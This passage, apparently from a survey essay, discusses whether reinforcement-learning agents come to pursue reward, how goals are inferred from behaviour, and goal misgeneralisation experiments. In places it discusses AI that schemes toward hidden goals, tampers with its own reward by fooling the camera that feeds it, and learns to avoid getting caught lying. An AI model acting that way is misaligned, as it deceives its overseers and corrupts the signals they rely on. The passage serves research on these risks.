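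Byrnes thinks the agent's history can matter more than this comparison suggests. Early in training, when the agent has met only problems with sound tests, it might come to care about the task, about reward or about both. If it mostly cares about the task by the time it understands its situation, it may avoid experiences that would change this. Regularisation, which penalises some settings of the parameters, could also favour a policy that earns slightly less reward. Lukas Finnveden, another commenter, found Byrnes's account plausible if reward and the task differ only in rare, extreme cases, but less plausible if they always differ slightly, because the agent can't avoid those differences.

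Christiano's argument seems strong against the idea that agents will care only about the intended task, but weaker as evidence that they will pursue the reward signal. In his own description, doing the task leads people to think the agent has done it, which leads to high reward and then to selection. In the programming example, an agent that cares about passing tests earns 100, and so does one that cares about the number in the reward log. If the two always earn the same reward in training, training gives no reason to prefer the second.

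Richard Ngo partly agrees with Turner. He expects reward to be a hard goal to learn because it is abstract and, unlike images or text, isn't part of what the agent observes during an episode. The goal is also hard to interpret after training, when nobody computes a reward. But he thinks Turner goes too far in seeing no strong reason to focus on reward-seeking, because training reinforces policies that get high reward.

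Christiano replied that some agents learn to predict reward directly, so reward should be no harder for them to represent than anything else. He added that developers often train on samples of real use, where reward keeps a clear meaning. Ngo then narrowed his doubts to the claim that an agent would want reward for its own sake over the long term. He found it plausible that an agent would want reward for its own sake on the current episode, or would seek it as a means to some other long-term goal.

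### Different motives that earn the same reward

Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, developed the selection argument into what they call the *behavioural selection model*. It asks which patterns of thought lead to actions in training that cause those same patterns to survive. In a follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, Mallen gives three prominent answers:

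- *Fitness-seekers* want to influence the system's behaviour once people use it, or want something that leads closely to this, such as reward.
- *Schemers* want something else in the long term and seek that influence as a means to it.
- *Kludges* combine many narrower aims that together earn high reward in training, such as writing correct programs, hard-coding answers when the tests are faulty and flattering the user.

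All three could earn 100 on the programming problems, but they would behave very differently if a new way of getting reward appeared. An agent that seeks reward would look for creative ways to exploit it, whereas a kludge would have no goal that applied to it and would probably carry on as before.

Since these agents earn the same reward, something else must determine which of them training produces. Mallen argues in Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) that simplicity may favour fitness-seekers. A single goal applies in every context, so training reinforces it more often than it does any narrow rule. A schemer also has a single goal, but it has to keep checking whether seeking reward still serves that goal. It never needs this extra reasoning to earn reward in training, so the reasoning might gradually weaken. Mallen still thinks it is far from certain that fitness-seekers will arise.

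A kludge might also be almost as simple as a goal. An agent whose goal is to pass tests still has to learn how to program, and that knowledge probably takes up much more of the network than the goal does. The goal may replace only a few short rules about faulty tests.

Mallen's argument raises a problem for the reward-signal reading, because reward on the current episode is only one of several things a fitness-seeker could want. Policy-gradient training reinforces each action according to its discounted return Gₜ, so an agent might instead seek the highest return for each action. The two goals lead to the same behaviour if the only reward comes at the end of the episode, as is standard for language models.

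An agent that seeks return and one that seeks the largest undiscounted total over the episode can choose differently when rewards arrive at several steps. Suppose γ = 0.9 and each agent can have a reward of 1 now or 1.05 at the next step. The delayed reward has a return of 0.9 × 1.05 ≈ 0.95, so the first agent takes the 1 and the second waits. Mallen describes a third possibility, an agent that wants people to deploy it and would give up reward for that. An observer who assumed that each of these agents wanted as much reward as possible on the episode would mispredict some of their choices.

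Mallen acknowledges in a follow-up that the model also has gaps. The main one is that it leaves out the possibility that an agent might change its own motivations by reflecting on them. Mallen thinks such reflection could be the dominant cause of what AI systems want.

### Agents that plan towards predicted reward

Some agents learn to predict the reward their actions will bring and choose actions based on those predictions, so reward has a role in every decision as well as in training. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would try to take control of its own reward.

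In the Hear This Idea podcast episode *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen uses a thought experiment to explain the problem. A magic box displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera films the box, a program reads the number from the image, and the agent receives the result. The agent doesn't know how the world works, so it has to learn how its actions affect the number.

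While the camera has a clear view of the box, the agent can't tell whether its reward depends on the box or on the camera's image. Suppose the box displays 0.4, and the agent could hold a card marked "1" in front of the camera. The card would leave the reward at 0.4 if reward depends on the box, but raise it to 1 if reward depends on the image. An agent that thinks the two equally likely expects 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.7 from trying the card, so it tries the card unless the drawbacks are too great. It then receives 1, because the program reads only the image.

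Cohen and colleagues make the general point that the agent "can never disambiguate the message from the referent". People may send a large reward to indicate that something in the world is satisfactory, but the agent may conclude that the sending of the reward satisfied them, and no observation can refute this. An earlier paper by Cohen, Badri Vellambi and Marcus Hutter, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), considers an agent that suspects its reward is the number stored in the computer and not the number the operator gives. The paper's proposed agent chooses actions to maximise reward in the current episode only, and the set-up is meant to confine any power it seeks to the box in which it works.

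Turner accepts that an agent can pursue reward if it is designed to, and he concedes that this is true of AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable hypothesis about the world and plans to maximise its reward. But he denies that real trained systems approach AIXI as a limit. In later discussions he said that a system optimises reward if most of its power comes from an explicit search for reward. He doesn't think this is true of AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, which combines search with learned judgements of positions. So Turner and Cohen can agree about an ideal planner but disagree about whether future systems will resemble one.

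Cohen's conclusion also depends on how the planner interprets reward. De Font-Reaulx's *Evidentialism about Reward* (2026) agrees that reward is a kind of evidence but reaches the opposite conclusion. In standard theory, the same number updates the agent and serves as its target. De Font-Reaulx argues that in people and animals, reward signals update the agent, but the target is a hidden quantity, "basic value", which the mind tries to estimate using reward as evidence. He compares this to vision, where signals from the retina update our estimate of how far away an object is, but the estimate is about the object, not the retina.

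An agent of this kind would have no reason to hold up the card, because it would treat the false reading as misleading evidence, like an optical illusion whose cause it knows. The two agents differ because Cohen and colleagues' agent starts by treating the received signal as a possible goal, whereas de Font-Reaulx's agent starts by assuming that the signal stands for something else. Even then, his agent learns the right target only if its model is sound and the evidence isn't systematically misleading. Learning could go wrong, for example, if healthy eating were what mattered but sugar produced the signal.

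### A simple update can produce an agent that tracks reward

The writer Gwern Branwen objects that Turner's argument fails even for the model-free methods it addresses. His example, which he credits to the neuroscientist Matthew Botvinick, uses a machine with two arms, only one of which gives reward. A simple network with no input learns to pull the left arm. If the reward moves to the right arm, the network keeps pulling left until further training slowly changes its behaviour. This network is the two-logit policy again, and Branwen agrees that reward isn't its target.

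He then considers a recurrent network, which has a memory and receives its past rewards as input. The training algorithm is the same, but the paying arm changes from time to time. After enough training, the designers can freeze the network's parameters, and it will still switch arms when the paying arm changes, after perhaps five pulls that earn nothing. It has learned to infer from its rewards which arm pays, although the algorithm that trained it contains no model of the machine.

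So we can't infer how an agent works from how its training algorithm works. (Branwen adds that an algorithm that plans can also train an agent that doesn't.) This is a good objection to inferring the absence of reward-seeking directly from the policy-gradient formula. It is weaker evidence that the network is a reward optimiser in Turner's sense, because finding the rewarded arm is the task on this machine, and the network never has to choose between the task and the reward. To separate the two, we would have to give it some way to raise its recorded reward without pulling that arm.

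### What language models know before reinforcement learning

Language models learn from text before reinforcement learning begins. Turner's original essay noted that this would change the starting point of training in ways he had not analysed. He has since withdrawn his argument that reward-seeking would have to start early to become an agent's main goal, and that an agent couldn't seek reward before it knew what reward was. He withdrew it because a language model already has the concept, so thoughts about reward may be present for training to strengthen.

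Turner now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, for two further reasons. Models may have learned from text the stereotype that clever AI systems always try to get reward, and may act it out. Giving a language model a chosen priority also seems easier than he expected, so developers who wanted a model to pursue reward could probably make it do so. He still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't spontaneously turn a system into a reward optimiser, and he has published criteria for what would prove him wrong.

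The concession is consistent with the mechanism he first described. The robot in his example had no thoughts about reward that pressing the button could strengthen, but a language model might. However, the concession makes his conclusion depend more on the particular model and how it was trained. Branwen goes further, arguing that language models do optimise reward because they have learned to imitate people who plan.

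Byrnes is mainly concerned with future agents that get most of their abilities from reinforcement learning, as he thinks people do. For such agents, he would soften Turner's claim from "won't" to "won't necessarily" try to maximise reward. He expects serious problems whether or not they try to. In *Reward Function Design*, he argues that a penalty for lying looks the same to the agent as a penalty for getting caught lying, so the agent will learn to avoid getting caught. He has written elsewhere that this outcome depends little on whether the agent thinks about its reward signal or simply comes to feel that undetected lying is fine.

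### How the dispute relates to the theorems

The theorems on Markov reward don't settle whether reward becomes an agent's goal or only shapes the agent. Abel and colleagues set aside the effect of reward on learning, so their main result limits which policies a reward can make optimal while all others are worse, but not which policies training can produce.

The eat-and-drink agent shows the difference. Suppose a network with a memory already takes whichever action it has taken less often, and designers train it further with a reward of 1 for either action. Many policy-gradient methods subtract the average reward before each update to make learning steadier. Here the average is 1, so every update is multiplied by 1 − 1 = 0, and the agent's behaviour does not change. An agent trained on a Markov reward can therefore behave in a way that no Markov reward over the single state makes strictly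 best.

Branwen's two-armed machine is a less contrived case. If the state records which arm is currently rewarded, then a reward of 1 for pulling that arm and 0 otherwise is Markov. Each time the rewarded arm changes, the trained network pulls the wrong arm five times and then the right one, all in the same state. A Markov reward over these states could make either arm strictly best in that state, but it could not make the wrong arm best for five pulls and the right arm best afterwards.

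An observer can still use the original reward to predict the network's behaviour well, as long as they remember that the network can't observe which arm gives the reward. They can then attribute its five mistakes to its beliefs. The balanced eater's behaviour is harder to explain this way, because its training reward favours no action and so gives no basis for predicting what it will do.

If training always reached the unique best stationary policy for a Markov reward, we would know in advance that a Markov reward described the agent. Turner's remarks about exploration undermine this inference, because real training doesn't meet the conditions of the convergence theorems. But they don't show that trained agents have dispositions no Markov reward can express. For example, an imperfectly trained maze agent might head for red objects, and a Markov reward can easily express that disposition.

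Turner's view doesn't depend on the theorems, and would be just as plausible if every task had a suitable Markov reward. A reward of 1 for reaching the door expresses that task perfectly, but an agent trained on it could still learn to seek doors, seek red things or follow the wall.

His view also does not follow from the theorems, because a reward can fail to express the designer's task and still become the agent's goal. For example, no Markov reward captures the two-state task of choosing each action exactly once, but a designer could still train an agent with an imperfect substitute, such as a reward of 1 for a₁ in the first state and a₂ in the second. The agent might then pursue that reward, and press a switch to raise it if it found one.

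Abel and colleagues' theorems concern which tasks a designer can state as a reward. Turner makes a different claim, that reward functions don't represent goals. He objects to treating the training reward as a statement of a goal even when the task is easy to state. If he is right, designers have less reason to worry about whether a reward expresses exactly what they want and more reason to study how it affects the agent.

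Turner's prediction contradicts only one of the four readings of "reward maximiser", the reward-signal reading. It is compatible with the as-if reading, because his robot's behaviour may be optimal for some reward even if the robot doesn't care about the button. The predictive reading may also hold, since a fitted reward for rubbish in the bin could predict what the robot does in new rooms. His story supports the internal-goal reading for some agents, because the robot leaves the button alone to serve a goal it already has. Whether a Markov reward could express that goal depends, for instance, on whether the goal requires a record of the past.

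## Inferring a reward from behaviour: too many answers, or none

An agent's training reward doesn't reveal its goal, so an observer who wants to describe the agent with a reward usually has to infer that reward from the agent's behaviour. This is called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), and it can fail in two ways. Several rewards may explain the behaviour equally well, a problem called *partial identifiability*. Or the behaviour may not fit any reward of the kind the observer is considering, as with the agent that balances eating and drinking in a single state. This second failure is a form of *misspecification*, which covers any case where the agent doesn't fit the observer's assumptions.

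### Three models of how a reward produces behaviour

IRL always needs an assumption about how a reward produces behaviour, known as a behavioural model. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, analyse the three that most algorithms use:

- An *optimal* agent takes only actions with the highest value.
- A *Boltzmann-rational* agent takes action a in state s with a probability proportional to exp(βQ*(s, a)). Here Q*(s, a) is the expected return from taking a and acting optimally afterwards, and a higher β means fewer mistakes.
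- A *maximum causal entropy* (MCE) agent maximises its reward plus the entropy bonus for unpredictable actions, with a weight of α.

The choice of behavioural model can reverse the inferred preference. Suppose an agent chooses between two rooms, with no discounting. The left room has one door, with a reward of 1, and the right room has two, with a reward of 0.5 each. A Boltzmann-rational agent with β = 1 goes left 62% of the time. An MCE agent with α = 1 also gets a bonus for having two doors to choose from, so the right room is worth 0.5 + log 2 ≈ 1.19 to it, and it goes right 55% of the time. An observer who saw an agent go right 55% of the time would infer that it preferred the right-hand doors if they assumed Boltzmann rationality, but the left-hand door if they assumed MCE.

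### Many rewards for one behaviour

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell recognised the problem of constant rewards when they formalised IRL in 2000. An observer can exclude these rewards by requiring the agent's actions to be strictly better than the alternatives, but many other rewards still fit the behaviour.

A short corridor illustrates the most important kind. It consists of two squares, A and B, followed by a door. The agent starts in A and can move forward, go back or wait. It gets a reward of 1 for going through the door, with γ = 0.9. *Potential shaping* replaces this reward R with

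R′ = R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where the potential Φ assigns any number to each state, except that it is 0 once the episode has ended. With Φ(A) = 0 and Φ(B) = 10, the rewards become:

| Move | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Forward from A to B | 0 | 9 |
| Wait in A | 0 | 0 |
| Forward from B through the door | 1 | −9 |
| Wait in B | 0 | −1 |
| Back from B to A | 0 | −10 |

Walking straight to the door has a return of 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 under the original reward and 9 − 0.9 × 9 = 0.9 under the shaped one. If the agent goes to B, back to A, to B again and then through the door, both returns are about 0.73. The potential added when the agent enters a square cancels out when it leaves, so shaping changes every route's return by the same amount, −Φ(A), which is 0 here.

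Reading the shaped rewards as the agent's likes and dislikes would suggest that it loved square B and hated the door. So even a reward that fits behaviour perfectly may be a poor guide to an internal goal.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) lists further changes to a reward that leave behaviour the same. One of them, *S′-redistribution*, moves reward between the possible results of an action while keeping the average constant. For example, if a step succeeds 80% of the time and otherwise slips, a reward of 1 for success and 0 for slipping averages 0.8. A reward of 0 for success and 4 for slipping has the same average.

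An optimal agent's behaviour narrows down the reward even less, because it shows which action is best but not by how much. If the agent always turns left at a junction, turning right could be slightly worse or disastrous. To construct another reward that fits, we can choose any values for the states, then set the rewards so that the best actions achieve exactly those values and the others fall short by any amount. Skalse and colleagues call this change of reward an *optimality-preserving transformation*.

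The table below summarises their results, together with Skalse and Abate's later ones, assuming that the observer knows the whole policy, the environment, the discount factor, and β or α.

| Behavioural model | What behaviour leaves undetermined | What the observer can still work out in the same environment |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | Any optimality-preserving transformation | The optimal policies, but usually not how the others rank |
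| Boltzmann-rational | Potential shaping and S′-redistribution | The ranking of all policies |
| Maximum causal entropy | Potential shaping and S′-redistribution | The ranking of all policies |

The first row also requires the agent to take every optimal action at least sometimes. If two routes are equally good and the agent always picks the same one, the observer can't tell whether the other is also optimal. Recordings of behaviour contain less information than the policy. If an agent always goes straight to the door, recordings show little about what it would do elsewhere in the maze.

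In the Boltzmann-rational model, agents that make mistakes reveal more about their rewards than agents that don't, because the frequency of mistakes shows the strength of a preference. If a mouse goes to the cheese 80% of the time, then β times the difference in value between its two options is log(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.39. A mouse that always goes to the cheese shows only which option it prefers. Skalse and colleagues find the same effect when people compare pairs of behaviours, but they stress that it depends heavily on the noise having the assumed form.

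### Why the ambiguity matters in a new environment

The ambiguity in the table does little harm if the observer only predicts behaviour in the environment where they watched the agent. The rewards that fit the behaviour all have the same optimal policies there and, under the two noisy models, rank every policy in the same way. But the predictive reading requires a reward to work in new situations, where these rewards can give completely different predictions.

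In the corridor, suppose the observer wants to predict a less patient agent with the same goal and a discount factor of 0.8. Under the original reward, this agent still goes through the door. Under the shaped reward, going through the door from B gives −9, while waiting in B forever gives a discounted total of −1/(1 − 0.8) = −5, so the observer wrongly predicts that the agent will stop just before the door. The observer makes the same mistake with a discount factor of 0.88, or even 0.899 if Φ(B) is 1,000 instead of 10.

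A change in the floor can have the same effect. Suppose the agent can also wait for a reward of 0.5 instead of taking the slippery step. The step averages 0.8 under both rewards, so the agent takes it. If someone repairs the floor so that the agent never slips, the step is worth 1 under one reward and 0 under the other, so the agent would take the step under the first and wait under the second. With more extreme rewards, a much smaller change in the floor can alter the prediction. A reward of −1,000 for success and 4,004 for slipping also averages 0.8, but if the chance of slipping falls from 20% to 19%, the average drops to about −49 and the agent would wait.

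S′-redistribution isn't available if the reward depends only on the state and action, but potential shaping can still lead to wrong predictions when the environment changes. In the corridor, moving forward from A has a shaped reward of 9. An observer who keeps the same table of rewards after someone builds a wall between A and B will predict that the agent walks into the wall forever.

Skalse and Abate prove that such failures are general. For all three behavioural models, two rewards that fit the original behaviour can rank all policies in opposite orders after any change in the transition function, however small. The same is true of any change in the discount factor, unless the agent's actions have no effect on what happens next.

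These theorems describe what an observer can infer with certainty from behaviour alone. In the corridor, an observer who prefers simple rewards would choose the original reward, which has a single non-zero entry, and would predict correctly. But according to *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025), most existing methods pick an arbitrary reward that fits the behaviour and treat it as the true one, without estimating how wrong the result might be.

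Lazzati and Metelli propose choosing the answer with the smallest worst-case error instead. If one route's advantage over another ranges from −0.2 to 0.6 across the rewards that fit the behaviour, the best estimate is 0.2, with an error of at most 0.4. The observer can use this error bound to judge whether they have enough information to make the prediction. When the answer has to be a reward, the best choice may be one that doesn't fit the observed behaviour, because it lies between several that do.

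### Watching the agent in several environments

An observer can rule out more rewards by watching the agent in several environments and keeping only the rewards that fit its behaviour in all of them. If the observer also watches the less patient agent in the corridor and sees it go through the door, they can rule out the shaped reward. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh let the observer choose the environments, which can narrow the possibilities efficiently. For example, if the observer knows that a robot's penalty for an accident is between 0 and 1,000, they can offer it a trip that is worth taking only if the penalty is below 500. The robot's choice shows which half of the range contains the penalty, and each further well-chosen offer halves the range again.

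Cao and colleagues proved that two sufficiently different environments or discount factors can determine an MCE agent's reward up to a constant. The argument is a matter of counting equations. If the agent has the policy π₁ in one environment and π₂ in another, its reward has to satisfy both of these equations for every state and action:

- r(s, a) = α log π₁(a | s) + V₁(s) − γ₁E₁[V₁(s′)]
- r(s, a) = α log π₂(a | s) + V₂(s) − γ₂E₂[V₂(s′)]

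V₁ and V₂ are the soft values of the states in the two environments, and E₁ and E₂ average over the possible next states. With one environment, the observer can choose any V₁ and calculate a reward that fits. With two, the right-hand sides must be equal. In a maze with 20 squares and four moves, this gives 80 linear equations for only 40 unknown values.

Adding a constant to every reward never changes the agent's behaviour, so behaviour can determine the reward only up to a constant. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland et al., 2022) gives a condition that observers can check. The reward is determined up to a constant exactly when the matrix of coefficients has the highest possible rank, which is 39 in this maze.

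### When the set of rewards becomes empty

Observing an agent in a new environment can narrow the set of rewards that might explain its choices. A reward that explains its choices in every environment always stays in the set, but if no such reward exists, the set can shrink until it is empty.

Suppose a delivery robot refuses any trip with more than a 1% risk of damage. Of the trips it allows itself, it chooses the one with the most parcels. An observer assumes that it maximises an expected reward, with u₁ for delivering one parcel, u₁₀ for ten, 0 for staying put and a penalty of λ for damage. The observer makes three observations, each in a different building:

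1. The robot takes a trip with one parcel and a 0.9% risk, so u₁ > 0.009λ.
2. It chooses ten parcels at a 0.9% risk over one parcel at a 0.1% risk, so u₁₀ − 0.009λ > u₁ − 0.001λ.
3. It refuses ten parcels at a 1.1% risk, so u₁₀ < 0.011λ.

The first two observations imply that u₁₀ > 0.017λ, which contradicts the third for any positive penalty. Any two of the three observations are compatible with some reward. For example, u₁ = 1, u₁₀ = 2 and λ = 100 fit the first two.

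In a small, finite set of environments, an observer can run this check with a linear programme, much as Abel and colleagues do for tasks. If the programme finds no reward, either the agent isn't maximising a single reward of the assumed kind or one of the observer's other assumptions is false. For example, the robot might have made a mistake or misjudged the risk on one of the trips. When the observer has only estimates of a noisy agent's probabilities, exact equations will almost never hold, so the observer has to decide how large a discrepancy to allow.

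The check is much weaker in a single environment, because almost any stationary policy there fits some reward. Behaviour in one environment can refute the hypothesis only if the agent acts differently at different times in the same state, or if how it randomises conflicts with the behavioural model.

### What an algorithm returns when no reward fits

Many IRL algorithms don't indicate when no reward fits the agent's behaviour. If an algorithm only requires the agent's actions to be at least as good as the alternatives, the all-zero reward always satisfies it. Algorithms that look for the most likely reward return the best available one, even if it fits badly.

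One example is the two-state task of choosing each action exactly once. Suppose an agent completes it by taking a₁ then a₂ half the time and a₂ then a₁ the other half. In each state, the agent takes each action half the time, so the best-fitting Boltzmann-rational model is one in which both actions are equally good. This model gives each of the four possible sequences a probability of 0.25, so it predicts that the agent will repeat an action half the time, which the agent never does. An observer couldn't detect this error from the fitted reward alone, but could by comparing the predicted sequences with the real ones.

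Skalse and Abate leave such cases out of their main results, because what an algorithm does with behaviour that its model rules out depends on how it was built. In one common case, the agent never takes some action, and they expect most sensible algorithms to act as if it took that action with a small probability. Their theorems also assume that the agent has a true reward, and describe what happens if the observer is wrong about how that reward leads to behaviour. The theorems therefore put no limit on the error for an agent without a true reward.

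### How large the errors can be

For agents that do have a Markov reward, Skalse and Abate work out exactly which mistakes are harmless. An observer who assumes the wrong β for a Boltzmann-rational agent still ranks policies correctly, because the mistake only rescales the reward; assuming β = 1 when it is really 2, for example, doubles every inferred reward. Assuming the wrong α for an MCE agent is equally harmless. These are the only errors guaranteed to preserve the full ranking under the two models. If the observer only needs the optimal policies, the Boltzmann-rational model works for any agent that gives every action some probability and the best actions the highest. The optimal model tolerates no misspecification.

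An observer who assumes the wrong discount factor can get an agent's preferences backwards. Suppose a Boltzmann-rational agent with β = 1 and γ = 0.9 chooses between a small prize now, worth 0.5, and a large prize ten steps away, worth 1. The large prize is currently worth 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35 to the agent, so it prefers the small prize by 0.15. An observer who knows that the large prize is worth 1, but assumes γ = 0.99, gives it a current value of 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90. To explain the agent's choices, the observer has to value the small prize at about 1.06. They will then predict that the agent prefers the small prize when both are available immediately, although it values the large one twice as much.

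Skalse and Abate prove that even a slight error in the discount factor or transition function makes it impossible to guarantee a distance of less than 0.5 between the inferred reward and the true one. They call a distance of 0.5 very large. The result holds for all three models, though for the discount factor it again excludes environments where actions have no effect.

Small errors in the observed policy can also cause large errors in the inferred reward. If a mouse goes to the cheese 50.25% of the time, an observer who records 49.75% will conclude that the mouse would rather avoid it. Skalse and Abate point out that their proof relies on rewards very close to zero, which few agents are likely to have.

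These are all worst-case results, and they don't show how large the error usually is. Skalse and Abate cite experiments in which Lawrence Chan and colleagues found that misspecified behavioural models could lead to large errors in the inferred reward, but that the errors became smaller as the models became more accurate.

### Agents whose preferences change over time

Errors about discounting are especially likely when the behaviour is human, because people often seem to discount *hyperbolically*, weighting a reward t steps away by 1/(1 + kt) instead of γᵗ. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) illustrates this with a gym membership. Buying it has a reward of −1, exercising −16 and enjoying the benefits 30. With k = 1, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the start, so it looks worthwhile.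 After the purchase, the rest of the plan is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home looks better.

Three kinds of agent with the same reward handle this conflict differently. A *resolute* agent keeps to its original plan and exercises. A *naïve* agent buys the membership, then changes its mind and goes home. A *sophisticated* agent foresees this and never buys the membership.

An observer who assumes ordinary, exponential discounting can explain the naïve agent's behaviour with a reward of 1 for buying memberships. This reward fits everything the agent did, but it wrongly predicts that the agent would buy a membership even if it could never use the gym. Exponential discounting is the only kind that never leads to changes of mind like this agent's.

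Skalse and Abate prove that in nearly all environments where episodes have a limited length, even an observer who knows how the agent discounts can't recover enough of the reward to work out what the agent would do if it discounted the next step differently. So the observer generally can't determine which policy would be best for the agent's reward under exponential discounting.

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh similarly warn people who use IRL that a reward may not capture an agent's preferences unless those preferences satisfy the four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms and a fifth, additivity. Suppose a robot can reach a prize through either of two corridors. The right corridor gives a reward of 3 but halves the value of whatever follows, while the left has no effect. If the prize is worth 4, going right is better, because it yields 3 + 2 = 5. If the prize is worth 10, going left is better, because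 going right yields only 3 + 5 = 8. An ordinary reward adds the same prize value to both routes, so it can't explain why the robot switches.

This robot needs no memory, and in each case some reward fits its choice. An observer who saw it only with the smaller prize would have no reason to suspect a problem, and would wrongly predict that the robot also goes right for the larger one.

### Goals and irrationality

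The methods discussed so far all fix the behavioural model in advance. An alternative is to infer the model and the reward together and prefer the simplest combination that fits. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved in *Occam's Razor is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* (2018) that this isn't enough to separate an agent's goals from its irrationality. As Skalse and Abate describe the result, there are always degenerate solutions that a preference for simplicity doesn't exclude.

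Take the maze agent that goes to the nearest red object, and suppose again that the shortest program for its behaviour takes 150 bits. At least three accounts are consistent with everything it does:

- It has a reward of 1 for reaching red objects and always chooses the best action.
- It has a reward of −1 for reaching red objects and always chooses the worst action.
- It has a reward of 0 for everything and simply runs the 150-bit program.

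Switching from the best action to the worst and changing the sign of the reward takes only a few extra bits, and the account with no goal needs little beyond the program itself. If an agent has real biases, the true account may well be longer than the degenerate ones, because it has to specify the biases and the goal separately.

The result is a serious problem for the internal-goal reading, because the three accounts differ on whether the agent wants red objects, wants to avoid them or wants nothing. It matters less for the predictive reading, because all three give the same predictions in every maze and an observer who only wants predictions can use the most convenient one. The choice would matter for prediction, however, if further training made the agent better at pursuing its reward. The agent would then reach red objects more efficiently on the first account and start avoiding them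 on the second.

One reply is to add assumptions that go beyond simplicity, as Armstrong and Mindermann themselves recommend. Even the weak assumption that the agent does better than chance by its own standards can rule out the account in which it always chooses the worst action. But we still can't tell which of its less efficient choices are mistakes and which reflect something else it wants. For example, an agent that takes a longer route past a window may be bad at planning or may like the view.

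Another reply is to learn the behavioural model from data. Rohin Shah and colleagues, whom Skalse and Abate cite, tested a method that learns the model and the reward in separate steps, but concluded that it faces significant practical challenges. With people, it's hard to find cases where an observer already knows the reward.

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer has only the agent's policy, but the developers of a trained agent can also examine its network and retrain it under different conditions. If they found that the network represented the positions of red objects, and that they could redirect the agent by altering those representations, the account on which the agent has no goal would look less plausible.

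### Inference without a single Markov reward

If no Markov reward fits, an observer could try a *reward machine*, which combines a reward with a small memory that changes when certain events occur. For the agent that visits the side room before going through the door, two memory states are enough, since the machine only has to record whether the agent has visited the room. The observer can use the same machine in a new maze, as long as they can identify the side room and the door.

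Mohamad Louai Shehab, Antoine Aspeel and Necmiye Ozay developed a way to infer such machines from behaviour in *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies* (2025). The observer needs to know what the agent does after different sequences of events. If those sequences are long enough, the method narrows the possibilities to the true machine and any others that the observer can't tell apart from it using the agent's behaviour. So the ambiguity remains, and the observer also has to know in advance which events might matter. The number of possible machines grows very quickly. There are 16 ways for the memory to change with two memory states and two kinds of event, and about 4.3 billion with four of each.

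We can also model an agent as switching between several rewards. Jingyang Ke and colleagues, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency for Characterizing Animal Behaviors* (2025), divide long recordings of animals into phases, each with its own reward, and let the recent past influence both the rewards and the switches. The method suits an animal that looks for water for a while and then explores.

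A method of this kind can fail if it uses only recent history. For the eat-and-drink agent, a model that switches between a reward for eating and one for drinking after every action makes the same wrong prediction after forced meals as a model that adds only the last action to the state. A longer memory would correct this but require more data. An observer who allows a new reward at every step can fit any sequence of actions, which makes the description empty again.

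Observers can also keep an ordinary reward and infer the agent's attitude to risk. In Skalse and Abate's choice between a guaranteed return of 5 and an even chance of 11 or nothing, a cautious agent takes the 5. If u is the agent's utility for the total return, with u(0) = 0, this choice implies that u(5) is more than half of u(11). If the agent prefers the gamble to a guaranteed return of 3, then u(3) is less than half of u(11). Lazzati and Metelli find in *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes* (2024) that the utility, like the reward, is only partially identifiable.

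With this approach, one curve can explain an agent's caution in many different environments, but the observer has to know the underlying reward already. The agent may also need to keep track of how much it has earned so far, because whether a gamble is attractive can depend on that total. An agent with a utility curve still maximises an expected value, so the approach can't explain the choices in Allais's paradox or the robot with a fixed limit on risk.

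A model with more freedom usually fits the recorded behaviour better, whether or not it describes the agent correctly. To test whether the extra memory, rewards or curves are worth including, the observer has to fit each model to part of the data and compare their predictions for the rest. Ke and colleagues report that their model of animal behaviour outperformed versions that did not use history. For those animals, a description with several rewards and some memory was more useful than one with a single Markov reward.

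## Whether trained agents behave as if they had one goal

Researchers can test trained networks more strictly than animals, because they know the training reward and can redesign the environment or alter the network's internal activity. They have used these advantages to test whether one goal still predicts an agent's choices after such changes.

Suppose that the maze agent, which trained where every door was red, moves to new mazes, and a reward for reaching doors no longer predicts what it does. There are at least four possible explanations:

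- It has a goal other than its training reward, such as reaching red objects.
- Several influences compete. For example, it goes to red objects when they are close and to doors otherwise.
- Its choices are noisy, and it would choose differently if it ran the same maze again.
- Its behaviour follows a pattern that no Markov reward can express, such as turning left on its first visit to a junction and right on its second.

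Only a pattern of the last kind would connect the experiments with the theorems on Markov reward. Another goal or a mixture of influences can usually be written as a Markov reward, though possibly a complicated one.

### Coins, corners and keys

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of agents that stay capable in a new environment but pursue the wrong thing. One agent learned CoinRun, a platform game that rewards it for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end, usually without collecting the coin. It missed the coin slightly less often than an agent that couldn't see it would have, so the coin may have had some influence.

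This behaviour fits the goal "move right", but the agent might instead have been heading for the wall at the end of the level. To test this, the researchers made the wall permeable. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it continued through it, which supports "move right".

The training method, PPO, uses an actor to choose actions and a critic to estimate the value of each situation, and in the same test the two did not match. The intended goal was the coin, but the critic gave its highest values to positions just in front of the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no clear difference to its estimates. The actor went right, so an observer who inferred the agent's goal from the critic would have wrongly predicted that the agent would stop at the wall.

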